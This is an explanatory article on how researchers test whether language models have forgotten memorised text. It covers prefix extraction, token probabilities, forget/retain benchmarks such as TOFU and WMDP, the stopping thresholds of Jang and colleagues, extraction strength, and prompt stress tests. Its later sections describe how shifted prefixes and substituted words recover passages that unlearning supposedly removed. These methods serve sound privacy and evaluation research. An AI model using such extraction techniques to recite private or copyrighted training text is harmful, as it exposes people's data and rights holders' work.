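# Testing whether a language model has forgotten memorised text: prefix extraction, localisation in the weights, and token probabilities

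## What the three kinds of test measure, and how they differ from forget/retain benchmarks

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to remove something from a trained model, such as one person's records or the text of a copyrighted book, without retraining it from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) recounts that technical experts and policymakers have promoted it since about 2016, at first as a way to comply with the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. Interest widened with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they can reproduce long stretches of their training text word for word. When The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, its filing included a 127-page exhibit of such cases. According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post, GPT-4 reproduced substantial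 portions of articles when given their opening sentences.

To check whether an unlearning method worked, most researchers use two sets of questions, one that the model should now fail and one that it should still answer. A smaller number test whether the model still has a particular passage memorised.

### From next-token probabilities to the probability of a passage

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so one prompt gives one output. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give many outputs.

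The same numbers also score a text that already exists. Run the model over the passage, note at each position the probability it gave to the token that really comes next, and multiply. For a passage $x_1, \dots, x_L$ that follows a prompt $p$:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_L \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(x_t \mid p, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used this formula on 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The formula needs only one pass of the model over the text, without generating anything.

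If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, the probability of the whole passage is $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$. At 0.9 per token, it is $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. The per-token probabilities are similar, but when sampled, the first model would produce the passage about three times in five and the second about once in two hundred. For a 100-token passage, 0.9 per token gives only 0.0027%. Ordinary prose often allows several choices for the next word, so a long passage that a model has never seen will nearly always have a tiny probability. A high probability for the whole passage is therefore a strong sign of memorisation.

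A single unlikely token can also make the product very small. If all 50 tokens in a passage have probability 0.99, the passage has probability 0.61. If one of them falls to 0.001, the passage's probability falls to about 0.0006. An unlearning method could therefore make a passage very unlikely by changing the model's prediction at only one position. Whether that counts as forgetting depends on what the person asking for deletion wanted.

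Greedy decoding reduces all of this to a yes or a no, which can disagree with the passage's probability in both directions. Suppose the true token has probability 0.4 at each of 50 positions and every other token has less. Greedy decoding then reproduces the passage perfectly, although the chance of sampling it is only about $10^{-20}$. Now suppose the true token has probability 0.99 at 49 positions, but 0.49 at the remaining one, where another token has 0.51. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token there and the test records a failure, yet sampling would produce the passage about 30% of the time.

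### Verbatim memorisation: a prefix of K tokens, a suffix of L

In prefix extraction, the standard test, the tester splits a training passage into a prefix of K tokens and a suffix of the next L tokens. The tester then prompts the model with the prefix and counts the passage as verbatim memorised if the model produces the suffix exactly. Much later work builds on the definition in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), which calls a string $s$ extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contains some $k$-token string $p$ directly followed by $s$, and the model produces $s$ from $p$ under greedy decoding. In the paper's example, the training set contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model produces the number when prompted with the first four words, the number is extractable with four words of context.

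The lengths K and L are conventions. The most common choice is 50 tokens each, but *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes et al., 2024) lists earlier work that used prefixes of up to 500 tokens and other work that used 32 tokens for both the prefix and the suffix. Older studies checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the suffix exactly, whereas *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) still defines memorisation through prefix and suffix but scores the suffix's probability.

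A word-for-word match with a training document does not prove that the model memorised that document. The Stanford post gives an example from Pythia 6.9B, an open model with public training data. Prompted with part of a list of medical abbreviations, the model continued it word for word as in a document that occurs only once in its training data. A copy of the model saved before training reached that document wrote the same continuation, so the model could work out the list from what it had learned elsewhere.

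In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) address this worry by running the same extraction test on training text and on matched text that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training data ends. The score on the unseen text shows how well the model can do when the text is merely predictable, and a training passage counts as memorised only if it beats that score. With ten-token suffixes, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen passages about 24% as often as training passages. A study without the comparison would have counted every training passage the model reproduced as memorised, so a short suffix is a weak test.

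### Outputs, probabilities and weights

People conflate three separate things when they talk about what a model "remembers": what it outputs, what probability it gives a text, and what is stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

A model's output depends on the prompt, the decoding rule and, under sampling, chance. The probability of a passage after a given prefix exists whether or not anyone generates the passage, and it can reveal memorisation that no output ever would. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with matched books outside it. They called a 50-token suffix memorised only if its probability exceeded a threshold, which lay between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$ depending on the book. Over 50 tokens, these thresholds correspond to a typical probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 per token, which is high for prose that a reader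 could not have guessed. No feasible amount of sampling would make the model generate a passage with a probability near these thresholds, so the paper reserves "extractable" for memorised text that a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce.

Storage is harder to test. If a model can reproduce a long and distinctive text from a short prompt, the information must be in its weights, because, in a line that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues quote, "There is nowhere else it could be." But a failed extraction may only mean that the tester chose the wrong prompt, and Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues state that failure is no evidence against memorisation. This is a problem for unlearning, where people report failure to extract as success.

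It is also unclear whether memorised text is stored in specific weights. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argue that verbatim memorisation results from many interacting factors, including general language ability, rather than from specific weights. If they are right, a search for the weights that hold one paragraph may find only part of what produces it.

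### Unlearning and the retrained reference model

In its strict sense unlearning has little to do with strings. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the part that someone wants removed (the forget set) and $R$ the rest (the retain set). Train a new model from scratch on $R$ alone. This is the retrained reference model, and nothing in $F$ can have influenced it. An unlearning method succeeds to the extent that its result resembles that model. Because training involves chance, the comparison is between distributions over possible models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, write the approximate version as

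$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

where $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning, $\Theta_R$ the retrained one, $\mathcal{L}$ the distribution of each, and $\tau$ the tolerated difference. Exact unlearning means no difference. Researchers may measure the distance between weights or between behaviours, but the baseline is always retraining. A finite list of prompts cannot settle the matter: exact unlearning, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, put it, is "not agreement on a finite prompt set".

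Early methods followed the definition literally. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes SISA, a 2021 scheme that splits the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion request requires retraining only the sub-models trained on that data. Developers have to plan for this before training starts, so it can't be applied to a language model that already exists, and retraining a whole model with billions of weights is too expensive to repeat for each request. Most current methods adjust the finished model instead. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, changing the weights so that the chosen text becomes less probable.

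The retrained model is a demanding standard, and somebody has to decide what belongs in $F$. Bogen and colleagues note that the developer of an image generator could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman it finds and still leave in photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that models trained on the same data in a different order diverge within a few steps of the same unlearning method, so a method that ignores the order cannot guarantee a match with the retrained model in every case. A retrained model can still be used for comparison in a single experiment, if training one is feasible.

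### The forget/retain benchmark

Usually nobody can. Developers seldom publish their training data, and even with the data in hand the cost is out of reach for most research groups. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, give these as the reasons why the field turned to benchmarks. By their account such a benchmark can have up to four parts:

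- a base model, sometimes with extra data for teaching it the material that it will later have to lose;
- forget data and retain data for the unlearning method to work on;
- two sets of test questions, on the material to forget and on the material to keep;
- metrics for scoring the answers.

Only the question sets are essential to a forget/retain benchmark, so papers use "forget set" to mean either a piece of the training data or a list of questions.

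TOFU, one of the two most used benchmarks, has all four parts. It fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, 20 about each of 200 invented authors. The task is to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors and keep the others. Because the authors are fictitious, the model's earlier training data cannot have included them. Producing a retrained reference model therefore takes little compute, since only the fine-tuning has to be repeated, without the authors to be forgotten. WMDP, the other benchmark, fits the definition less closely. It consists of expert multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity whose answers could help someone build a weapon or mount an attack. The model picked up this knowledge somewhere in its general training, so there is no exact forget set to leave out and no reference model to compare with. Success means a low score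 on these questions and an undiminished score on ordinary college-level ones.

Thaker and colleagues surveyed the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in an open online collection and found that 82% evaluated their methods with the forget/retain structure. Almost half used at least one of five benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP alone accounted for 31%, and papers that used the top five drew about 80% of all citations in the set. The researchers acknowledge that the collection reflects its curator's choices, and they used the survey to motivate experiments in which small changes to benchmark questions undid reported successes. Still, later work shows no sign of moving away from the design. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built their shared testing framework around TOFU, WMDP and a third benchmark, MUSE, as the three most cited and used, though they also included measures of verbatim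 memorisation. *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026), a method paper, reports results on the same three benchmarks.

### Three narrower kinds of test

Thaker and colleagues distinguish forget/retain evaluation from work that "focuses more narrowly on data memorization". They divide this work by what each study tries to show: that prompting with part of a passage no longer recovers the rest, that the memorised text has a location in the weights, or that certain tokens in the text have very low probability after unlearning.

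Each kind of study examines a different one of the three matters above. Prefix extraction tests the model's outputs. It is the easiest test to run, because the tester only has to send prompts, and the easiest to pass for the wrong reason, because another prompt might have recovered the passage. Measuring token probability requires access to the model's scores. It detects a passage that greedy decoding narrowly misses, but the result still depends on the prefix the tester chose. Localisation means identifying the weights, neurons or layers responsible for a memorised passage, and it requires access to the model itself. In principle it comes closest to testing whether the passage is still stored, but the tester has to show that the located weights are responsible for the passage. This usually means changing them and checking what the model then outputs, which relies on the other two kinds of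 evidence.

The division takes up one sentence in the paper, and the studies cited there fit it loosely. Huang, Yang and Potts are cited under failed prefix recovery, but their main finding about unlearning was that altered prompts brought back supposedly deleted text. Of the four papers cited for localisation, the titles of two are questions about whether it works or helps. It is therefore safer to treat the three headings as kinds of test than as established results. The distinction between these tests and benchmarks is also unclear. One of the five popular benchmarks in the survey, the Training Data Extraction Challenge, consists of 20,000 easily extracted passages from the Pile, a large public training set. Researchers use it mainly to test defences against exact extraction.

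### One string, or all influence

People who test for a string want the model to stop holding, or at least stop producing, one sequence of tokens, while those who work from the retraining standard want to remove every effect of some data, including the facts, style and skills the model learned from it. Yoon and colleagues insist that a method that lowers the likelihood of a particular string is suppression, and that calling it unlearning overstates what it does. They would say the same of training a model to refuse. That is a fair point about terminology, but a publisher whose only complaint is that a chatbot recites its books may be content with suppression.

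Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Obliviate*, designed a method to stop a model reciting memorised text. At regular intervals in the text, such as every five tokens, they train the model to shift probability from the original token to other likely candidates. At the remaining positions they train it to predict as before. Lowering the probability of one token lowers the probability of the whole passage, and the method does this many times. They first tested it on synthetic articles of about 380 words that they had trained several models to recite. Before treatment, the longest sequence of words shared by the output and the original, not necessarily unbroken, was more than 360 words. Afterwards it was four or five. For excerpts from well-known novels, which the models had memorised in ordinary training, it fell to between two and five words. Scores on four standard benchmarks stayed within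 1% of the baseline.

The authors want the treated model to still understand what "Harry Potter" is and answer questions about it. Their four benchmarks measure general ability rather than knowledge of the novels, so they do not show how well the model does this. If it works as intended, two properly run tests will give opposite results. When prompted with the opening of a chapter, the model will produce something other than the chapter, and the tester will record a success. But it will also correctly answer the 300 questions from "Who's Harry Potter?", a forget/retain benchmark that Russinovich himself published with Ronen Eldan in 2023, and a tester using that benchmark will record a failure.

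Conversely, a model can still complete a string after every exact copy has been removed from its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. Some passages survived in the data as near-duplicates or shorter fragments, and others were patterns, such as counting, that any competent model can continue. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with 1,000 passages on a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model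 and again found that a significant share could still be extracted. If the forget set consists only of the exact copies, these retrained models are the reference for perfect unlearning, yet they fail a prefix test that requires zero completions. A fairer test would check whether the unlearned model completes the passages more often than the retrained one does.

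## Continuing a memorised passage: the forgetting thresholds of Jang and colleagues (2022)

An unlearning method that trains a model to forget a passage needs a rule for when to stop. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) stop training once prefix tests show that the model continues the passage no better than it continues text it has never seen. To their knowledge, they were the first to try to unlearn a specific sequence of tokens from a language model. Later papers used their scores and data, and some also used their stopping rule.

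### Gradient ascent on the passage

Jang and colleagues used gradient ascent, the reversed training described above. For a passage $x_1, \dots, x_T$ they adjusted the weights to raise the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the passage's probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The method needs only the passage and no retain set. But the loss has no maximum, because $-\log P$ grows without limit as $P$ approaches zero, so the procedure has no built-in stopping point.

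Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Cost-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for Large Language Models*, showed that each unlearning step changes the raw scores used to compute next-token probabilities, lowering the true token's score and raising every other token's, whether or not that token would make sense there. After too many such steps a model can no longer write coherent text, so the stopping rule matters a lot.

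The experiments used open GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. These models are very small by the standards of 2026, and the results are mainly of historical interest. In the main experiment, the researchers unlearned 32 passages at once, each 200 tokens long, and averaged the results over five random draws of passages.

### The Training Data Extraction Challenge

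The passages came from Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022), a contest in recovering training text from GPT-Neo 1.3B. Contestants received 50 tokens from the Pile and had to supply the next 50. The organisers chose examples whose suffix the model generates exactly when given a prefix of some length, and whose 50-token prefix has only one continuation in the Pile.

Papers give the size of this set as either 15,000 or 20,000 examples, and both figures come from the organisers. The full benchmark has 20,000. Google Research released a file of 15,000, containing both prefixes and suffixes, for developing attacks, and the validation and test rounds used another 1,000 each. Jang and colleagues sampled from the 15,000. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, also give that figure, while Cha and colleagues give 20,000 but probably drew on the same file. The release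 also includes the 100 tokens before each prefix, which is why unlearning papers describe passages of 200 tokens although the contest used 100.

The set is popular because it saves researchers from searching the 800-gigabyte Pile for strings that a model has memorised. The challenge provides thousands of them, for models whose weights and training data are both public. The set also provides a baseline for comparing methods. The main results table in Cha and colleagues repeats the 2022 figures for gradient ascent almost digit for digit, next to those for their own method.

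Choosing passages because they are easy to extract biases the sample, though. The examples Jang and colleagues print include a standard software licence, a publisher's list of office addresses, a newspaper's notice about complaints and a journal's acceptance letter. Much of this is stock text that probably occurs, in whole or in part, in many other documents.

### Memorisation accuracy and extraction likelihood

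The stopping rule uses two scores. Memorisation accuracy, which comes from an earlier study of how models memorise during training, is the share of positions at which the model ranks the true token first when it has the true text up to that point:

$$\mathrm{MA}(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}\big\{\arg\max_v P(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = x_{t+1}\big\}$$

Extraction likelihood was new. The tester cuts the passage after the first token, then after the second, and so on. Each time the model continues from the cut by greedy decoding. The score is the average share of $n$-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive tokens) in the model's continuation that also occur in the true one:

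$$\mathrm{EL}_n(x) = \frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n} \mathrm{Overlap}_n\big(f(x_1,\dots,x_t),\; x_{t+1},\dots,x_T\big)$$

Here $f$ is the greedy continuation, no longer than the true one. (Jang and colleagues print both sums with each prefix one token shorter, which leaves the first term with no prefix at all. Shifting by one gives the model at least one token to go on.)

Take the invented string "Mira keeps the spare key upstairs" and count each word as a token. Suppose that after "Mira" the model's first choice is "said", that it then gets "the", "spare" and "key" right, and that after "key" it prefers "in". It has ranked the true token first at three of five positions, so memorisation accuracy is 0.6. For extraction likelihood with $n = 2$, there are four prefixes to try:

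| Prefix | Greedy continuation | Generated pairs found in the true continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mira | said she was very tired | 0 of 4 |
| Mira keeps | the spare key in | 2 of 3 |
| Mira keeps the | spare key in | 1 of 2 |
| Mira keeps the spare | key in | 0 of 1 |

The average of 0, 0.67, 0.5 and 0 is about 0.29.

Extraction likelihood measures how much of the model's greedy continuation from each prefix matches the original passage. Despite its name, it is not a probability. Jang and colleagues set $n = 10$ because they count an extraction as successful when the model reproduces ten tokens in a row. The score is slow to compute, since a 200-token passage needs 190 generations. Dong and colleagues saved time by testing only every fortieth prefix length.

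### Setting the threshold, and the results

A model can guess some of any text correctly, so zero would be the wrong target for either score. Jang and colleagues measured how much it can guess using 10,000 sequences of 200 tokens from the Pile's validation data, which GPT-Neo had not trained on. The sequences had the same mix of domains as the training data. For the 1.3-billion model, extraction likelihood on this unseen text averaged 5.68% and memorisation accuracy averaged 33.27%, meaning that the model picked the right next token about a third of the time. A passage counts as forgotten when both of its scores are at or below these averages.

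All three models reached their thresholds. The table gives each figure before and after unlearning 32 passages. "Tasks" is average accuracy on nine multiple-choice and similar tests, and "dialogue" is a word-overlap score on four conversation datasets. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary Pile text, so lower is better.

| GPT-Neo | Extraction likelihood, % (threshold) | Memorisation accuracy, % (threshold) | Tasks, % | Dialogue | Perplexity |
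|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 30.9 → 1.0 (4.99) | 77.4 → 27.4 (29.94) | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.8 → 577.6 |
| 1.3B | 67.6 → 1.9 (5.68) | 92.2 → 30.4 (33.27) | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 11.5 → 15.8 |
| 2.7B | 70.4 → 1.6 (5.53) | 93.4 → 31.0 (34.02) | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.4 → 17.9 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that larger models are "strong unlearners". The 2.7-billion-parameter model needed fewer passes over the passages than the smallest model (about 11, against 17) and kept nearly all of its task and dialogue scores. Unlearning also took millions of times less computation than training a model from scratch. The 2.7-billion-parameter model's perplexity still rose by about 70%. The researchers attribute this to gradient ascent flattening the probabilities without much changing which token is most probable. That is plausible for the two larger models but hard to extend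 to the smallest, whose dialogue score also collapsed.

Results also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, unlearning one sample of 32 passages raised the smallest model's accuracy from 37.6% to 45.6%, while unlearning another lowered it to 2.6%. The effect also depended on the kind of text. After ten passes over eight passages from a single domain, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's extraction likelihood fell below 1% in seven of the eight domains tested, but stayed at 12.1% for court opinions. Average task accuracy fell by 0.4 points after unlearning e-mails and by 4.5 points after unlearning patent text.

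Unlearning 128 passages at once did substantial damage at every model size. Splitting the same passages into four groups and unlearning one group after another did almost none. The later groups took only one or two passes to unlearn, and the researchers suggest this may be because the passages resemble one another. If so, the model partly lost a general tendency to recite stock text.

Much of the damage came from gradient ascent rather than from the threshold. Cha and colleagues applied the same rule with a loss that raises the probability of the next most probable token in place of the true one. They also used a retain set and a small number of added weights chosen for their importance to the passages. Their version of the smallest model met both thresholds with a perplexity of 24.0.

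### What "no better remembered than unseen text" establishes

Comparing a passage with unseen text is sound in principle, and the control experiments of Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues described above rest on the same idea. But they matched the unseen text to the memorised text, whereas Jang and colleagues used an average over the whole Pile, and some passages are much easier or harder to guess than that average. A model retrained without one copy of the software licence would still predict far more than a third of its tokens, because it would have learned the licence from all the other copies. To meet the threshold, the unlearned model must become worse at predicting the licence than the retrained one. For a list of random digits, the threshold is too lenient. Guessing gets about one digit in ten right, so a model that gets three in ten right has almost certainly memorised some of the list,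 yet it meets the threshold. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold depends on which unseen samples they choose.

Jang and colleagues define forgetting for a single passage, but when they unlearned 32 passages at once, they compared the average with the threshold. One passage that the model still reproduces perfectly adds only 100/32, or about 3.1 percentage points, to the average extraction likelihood, which is below the 5.68% threshold for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The batch would also pass on memorisation accuracy if the other 31 passages averaged 31%. Nothing in the paper suggests this happened, but someone who had asked for one of the passages to be deleted could not rule it out from the published averages.

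The thresholds also set no lower limit. In one run with a single passage, the 2.7-billion-parameter model's memorisation accuracy ended at 3.0%, whereas about 34% is normal for unseen text. A model that scores this low on a passage has learned to avoid it, which is different from never having been trained on it. Dorna and colleagues found that methods that forget too aggressively do poorly on privacy tests because the resulting model behaves differently from a retrained one. A ruined model passes the thresholds most easily. When Dong and colleagues ran gradient ascent at its strongest setting on GPT-Neo 125M, extraction likelihood (with $n = 3$) fell to zero, but 99% of the three-token sequences in the model's ordinary writing were repeats.

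Requiring both scores to fall makes the rule stricter. In one experiment by Cha and colleagues, a variant of their method brought the 1.3-billion model's extraction likelihood down to 1.7% while memorisation accuracy stayed at 44.6%. The model hardly ever produced ten correct tokens in a row, yet it still ranked the true token first at nearly half of all positions. The rule rightly counts this as a failure. Even together, however, the two scores miss a true token that has only dropped to second place, and they use only the passage's own wording as the prompt. Jang and colleagues call varying the prefix length a naïve way to vary the strength of an attack. Passing the test means that, on average over the batch, greedy decoding from the original opening recovers no more of the passages than it would of typical unseen text. This is useful, but much weaker than the "privacy guarantee" that Jang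 and colleagues describe.

### Extraction strength

Researchers today more often report a third score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, took extraction strength from a 2021 study of training-data extraction and recommended it for unlearning. It depends on how much of an answer the tester must give away before the model completes the rest. For a question $q$ with an answer of $T$ tokens, let $k^*$ be the smallest number of answer tokens that, placed after the question, makes greedy decoding produce all the remaining ones exactly. Then

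$$\mathrm{ES} = 1 - \frac{k^*}{T}$$

If the answer has ten tokens and the model needs the first three to produce the rest, extraction strength is $1 - 3/10 = 0.7$. A score of 1 means that the model produces the whole answer from the question alone. If the model never completes the answer, $k^* = T$ and the score is 0.

Greedy decoding completes the answer from position $k$ only if the model's top prediction is correct at every later position. So $k^*$ is the position of the last mistake, and extraction strength is the share of the answer that comes after it. Memorisation accuracy, which recent papers call exact memorisation, counts correct predictions anywhere in the answer. Extraction strength can therefore never be higher than memorisation accuracy on the same answer.

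In the string about Mira, the model's last mistake is the last word, so extraction strength is 0, although the model predicted most of the sentence correctly. If it had ranked "upstairs" first, its last mistake would have been "keeps", the second word, and the score would have been $1 - 2/6 \approx 0.67$. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) gives a similar example and calls the score a "conservative lower bound on memorization". A model that gets every token right except the last scores the same as one that gets nothing right, and a different comma or capital letter near the end is enough to cause this. A low score therefore doesn't prove forgetting. A score above zero doesn't prove memorisation either, because a model that has never seen an answer may still predict its final full stop or the end of a stock phrase.

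Despite this weakness, extraction strength has done well in comparisons with other scores. Wang and colleagues measured five candidate scores before and after attacks on unlearned models, such as manipulative prompts and brief retraining on the deleted data. They looked for a score that changed regularly enough to preserve the models' ranking, and extraction strength was the most reliable overall. Dorna and colleagues compared 12 scores on 30 models that had learned the facts about TOFU's invented authors and 30 that had not. If one model is picked at random from each group, the one that learned the facts has the higher extraction strength about 92% of the time. After they combined this result with a measure of how stable each score is when a model is compressed or retrained, extraction strength ranked first with 0.85 out of 1, ahead of exact memorisation with 0.80.

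Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, extended the comparison to 20 scores and changed the stability measure to penalise falls as well as rises. Extraction strength was again the best of the scores that use only the model's outputs and predictions, at 0.875, while exact memorisation got 0.782. Two scores that use the model's hidden layers did better, at 0.902 and 0.951. Both comparisons used short answers from TOFU and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, so they do not show how the scores would rank on 200-token passages memorised in ordinary training.

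Current papers use extraction strength both to report results and to tune methods. *LACUNA* (2026) reports it together with exact memorisation for the deletion of personal details, such as e-mail addresses, from OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters. Yüce and colleagues choose training settings for TOFU by the gap in extraction strength between retained and forgotten answers, because it takes little compute. For the final evaluation they rephrase the questions and have another language model grade the answers. The two measures can give very different results. Their own method and a variant of the one by Dong and colleagues that targets only nouns and names had almost the same gap in extraction strength, 0.717 and 0.712. On the graded answers, with losses on retained questions subtracted, their method scored 78.1 out of 100 and the variant 35.4. The model trained with the variant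 had stopped producing the answers in their original wording, but it still gave much of their content when the questions were rephrased.

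## Changing the prompt: the stress tests of Huang, Yang and Potts (2024)

Jang and colleagues' stopping rule and the extraction-strength score both prompt the model with the passage's own wording. Huang, Yang and Potts found that when the small model they tested no longer recited a passage from its original opening, it often still recited it from a slightly altered one. They based their tests on experiments that traced how a model produces memorised text.

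### Two models from one checkpoint

Most studies of memorisation examine text that a model happened to memorise, so they cannot show what the model would have done without seeing it. To make that comparison, Huang, Yang and Potts took a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of a Pythia model and continued training from it twice. The control model received the next stretch of the original training data. The treatment model received the same data, except that a chosen passage replaced part of the text at regular intervals. In the main experiments, the inserted passages made up less than 0.04% of the data.

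The researchers collected 100 passages of 256 tokens from sources such as Wikipedia, BBC News and GitHub, all published after the Pile's cut-off date. They also made a copy of each passage with its tokens in random order. To measure memorisation, they prompted the model with stretches of 8 to 64 tokens from the passage and recorded the longest correct continuation under greedy decoding.

After training on a passage once, with 128 examples per training step, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could at best continue it for only about 12 tokens if it was ordinary text and about five if it was shuffled. Larger batches weakened the effect, and Pythia's original training used much larger ones, with 1,024 examples per step. With repetition, later checkpoints memorised longer stretches than earlier ones, and most checkpoints memorised real text better than shuffled tokens. A model that only stored sequences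 of tokens should do about equally well on both, so the difference suggests that memorising draws on what the model has already learned about language.

Later work supports the finding on repetition. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models of one, three and eight billion parameters from scratch on book excerpts repeated between one and 128 times. No model reproduced 50 tokens exactly from an excerpt it had seen fewer than eight times. Given a 50-token prompt, the largest model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens without error for 248 of 500 excerpts it had seen 128 times. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites experiments on the newer Hubble models as further evidence that verbatim memorisation requires substantial repetition.

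### Swapping internal states

As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, for every token. Huang, Yang and Potts ran the treatment model on a prefix that triggers a memorised passage, replaced one hidden state with the state from the same layer and position in a random text, and checked whether the model still produced the next memorised token. If no swap in the prefix changes that token, the model must be getting it from elsewhere, such as the words it has just generated.

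The Stanford AI Lab post illustrates this with the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, in which the Dursleys are proud to be "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The word "thank" depends on the name "Dursley" in the prompt. The word "much" depends only on "thank" and "very", so someone who had never read the book could guess it.

Many memorised tokens, like "much", did not depend on the prefix, both in passages inserted into the 160-million-parameter model and in passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorised in ordinary training. The further the model got into a passage, the fewer of its tokens depended on the prefix. Tokens that did not depend on it often followed grammar instead. For example, a direct object depended on the verb before it, and a closing bracket on the opening one. Tokens that did depend on the prefix usually did so through the middle layers, whose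 states represent something closer to meaning than to exact wording. No single state in the prefix encoded the whole passage.

The method may overstate how independent these tokens are, because it swaps only one state at a time. If two states carry the same information, replacing either one alone leaves the output unchanged.

In a second experiment the researchers moved hidden states from the treatment model into the control model, which had never seen the passages. Replacing the states at the last layer made the control model produce the next memorised token in 85% of cases, but no swap at a single layer made it produce four in a row with any regularity. They then tested which model's weights were doing the work. A feed-forward layer takes in a state for each token and computes an output. The researchers gave the control model either the treatment model's finished output for that layer,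 or only its input, so that the control model had to compute the output with its own weights. For each layer they calculated

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

where $p_{\text{out}}$ is the share of cases in which the control model produces the memorised token when given the output, $p_{\text{in}}$ the share when given only the input, and $p_{\text{none}}$ the share when given neither. If $R$ is 1, weights that never trained on the passage do the job as well as weights that did. In most layers $R$ was above 0.5, and a matching test on the attention layers, which move information between tokens, gave similar results. In a few early layers it was around 0.3, and the researchers think that these layers probably do store memorised information.

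The calculation leaves out tokens that the control model predicted correctly on its own, which were about a quarter of the 2,000 memorised tokens examined. The figure is unsurprising, since Jang and colleagues found that a GPT-Neo model of similar size correctly predicted about 30% of tokens in unseen text. A long word-for-word match therefore overstates how much the model had to memorise.

### Shifted prefixes and substituted words

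These findings motivate two stress tests. The position test tries prompts that end at different places, because the information about a passage is spread over many tokens, including ones the model generates along the way. It lengthens the original prefix by up to 20 tokens, or cuts tokens from its front until about the last 20 remain.

The semantic test follows from the finding that the triggering states are abstract. If meaning matters more than exact wording, a similar prompt should also produce the memorised text. The test replaces one word or one run of digits at a time with a similar one, using about ten substitutes per word from ChatGPT. The researchers generated about 1,000 altered prompts for each passage. Which substitutions work is hard to predict. Pythia 6.9B gave the memorised ending of the Dursley sentence when the prompt was about Mr and Mrs Weasley "residing at four Privet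 Drive". When the prompt kept the book's wording of the address and changed only the surname to Weasley, the model instead wrote that the couple were expecting their first child.

They ran the tests on GPT-Neo 125M, using 90 memorised passages, each with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. They unlearned the passages with gradient ascent, sparse fine-tuning (which adjusts only a small share of the weights) and neuron pruning (which switches off selected neurons). The table gives the average number of suffix tokens the model reproduced exactly. For the altered prompts, each passage's score is the highest from any prompt.

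| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prefixes | Substituted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

Huang, Yang and Potts summarise the rise as 10 to 15 tokens. For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages the model reproduced in full went from 22% to 56%.

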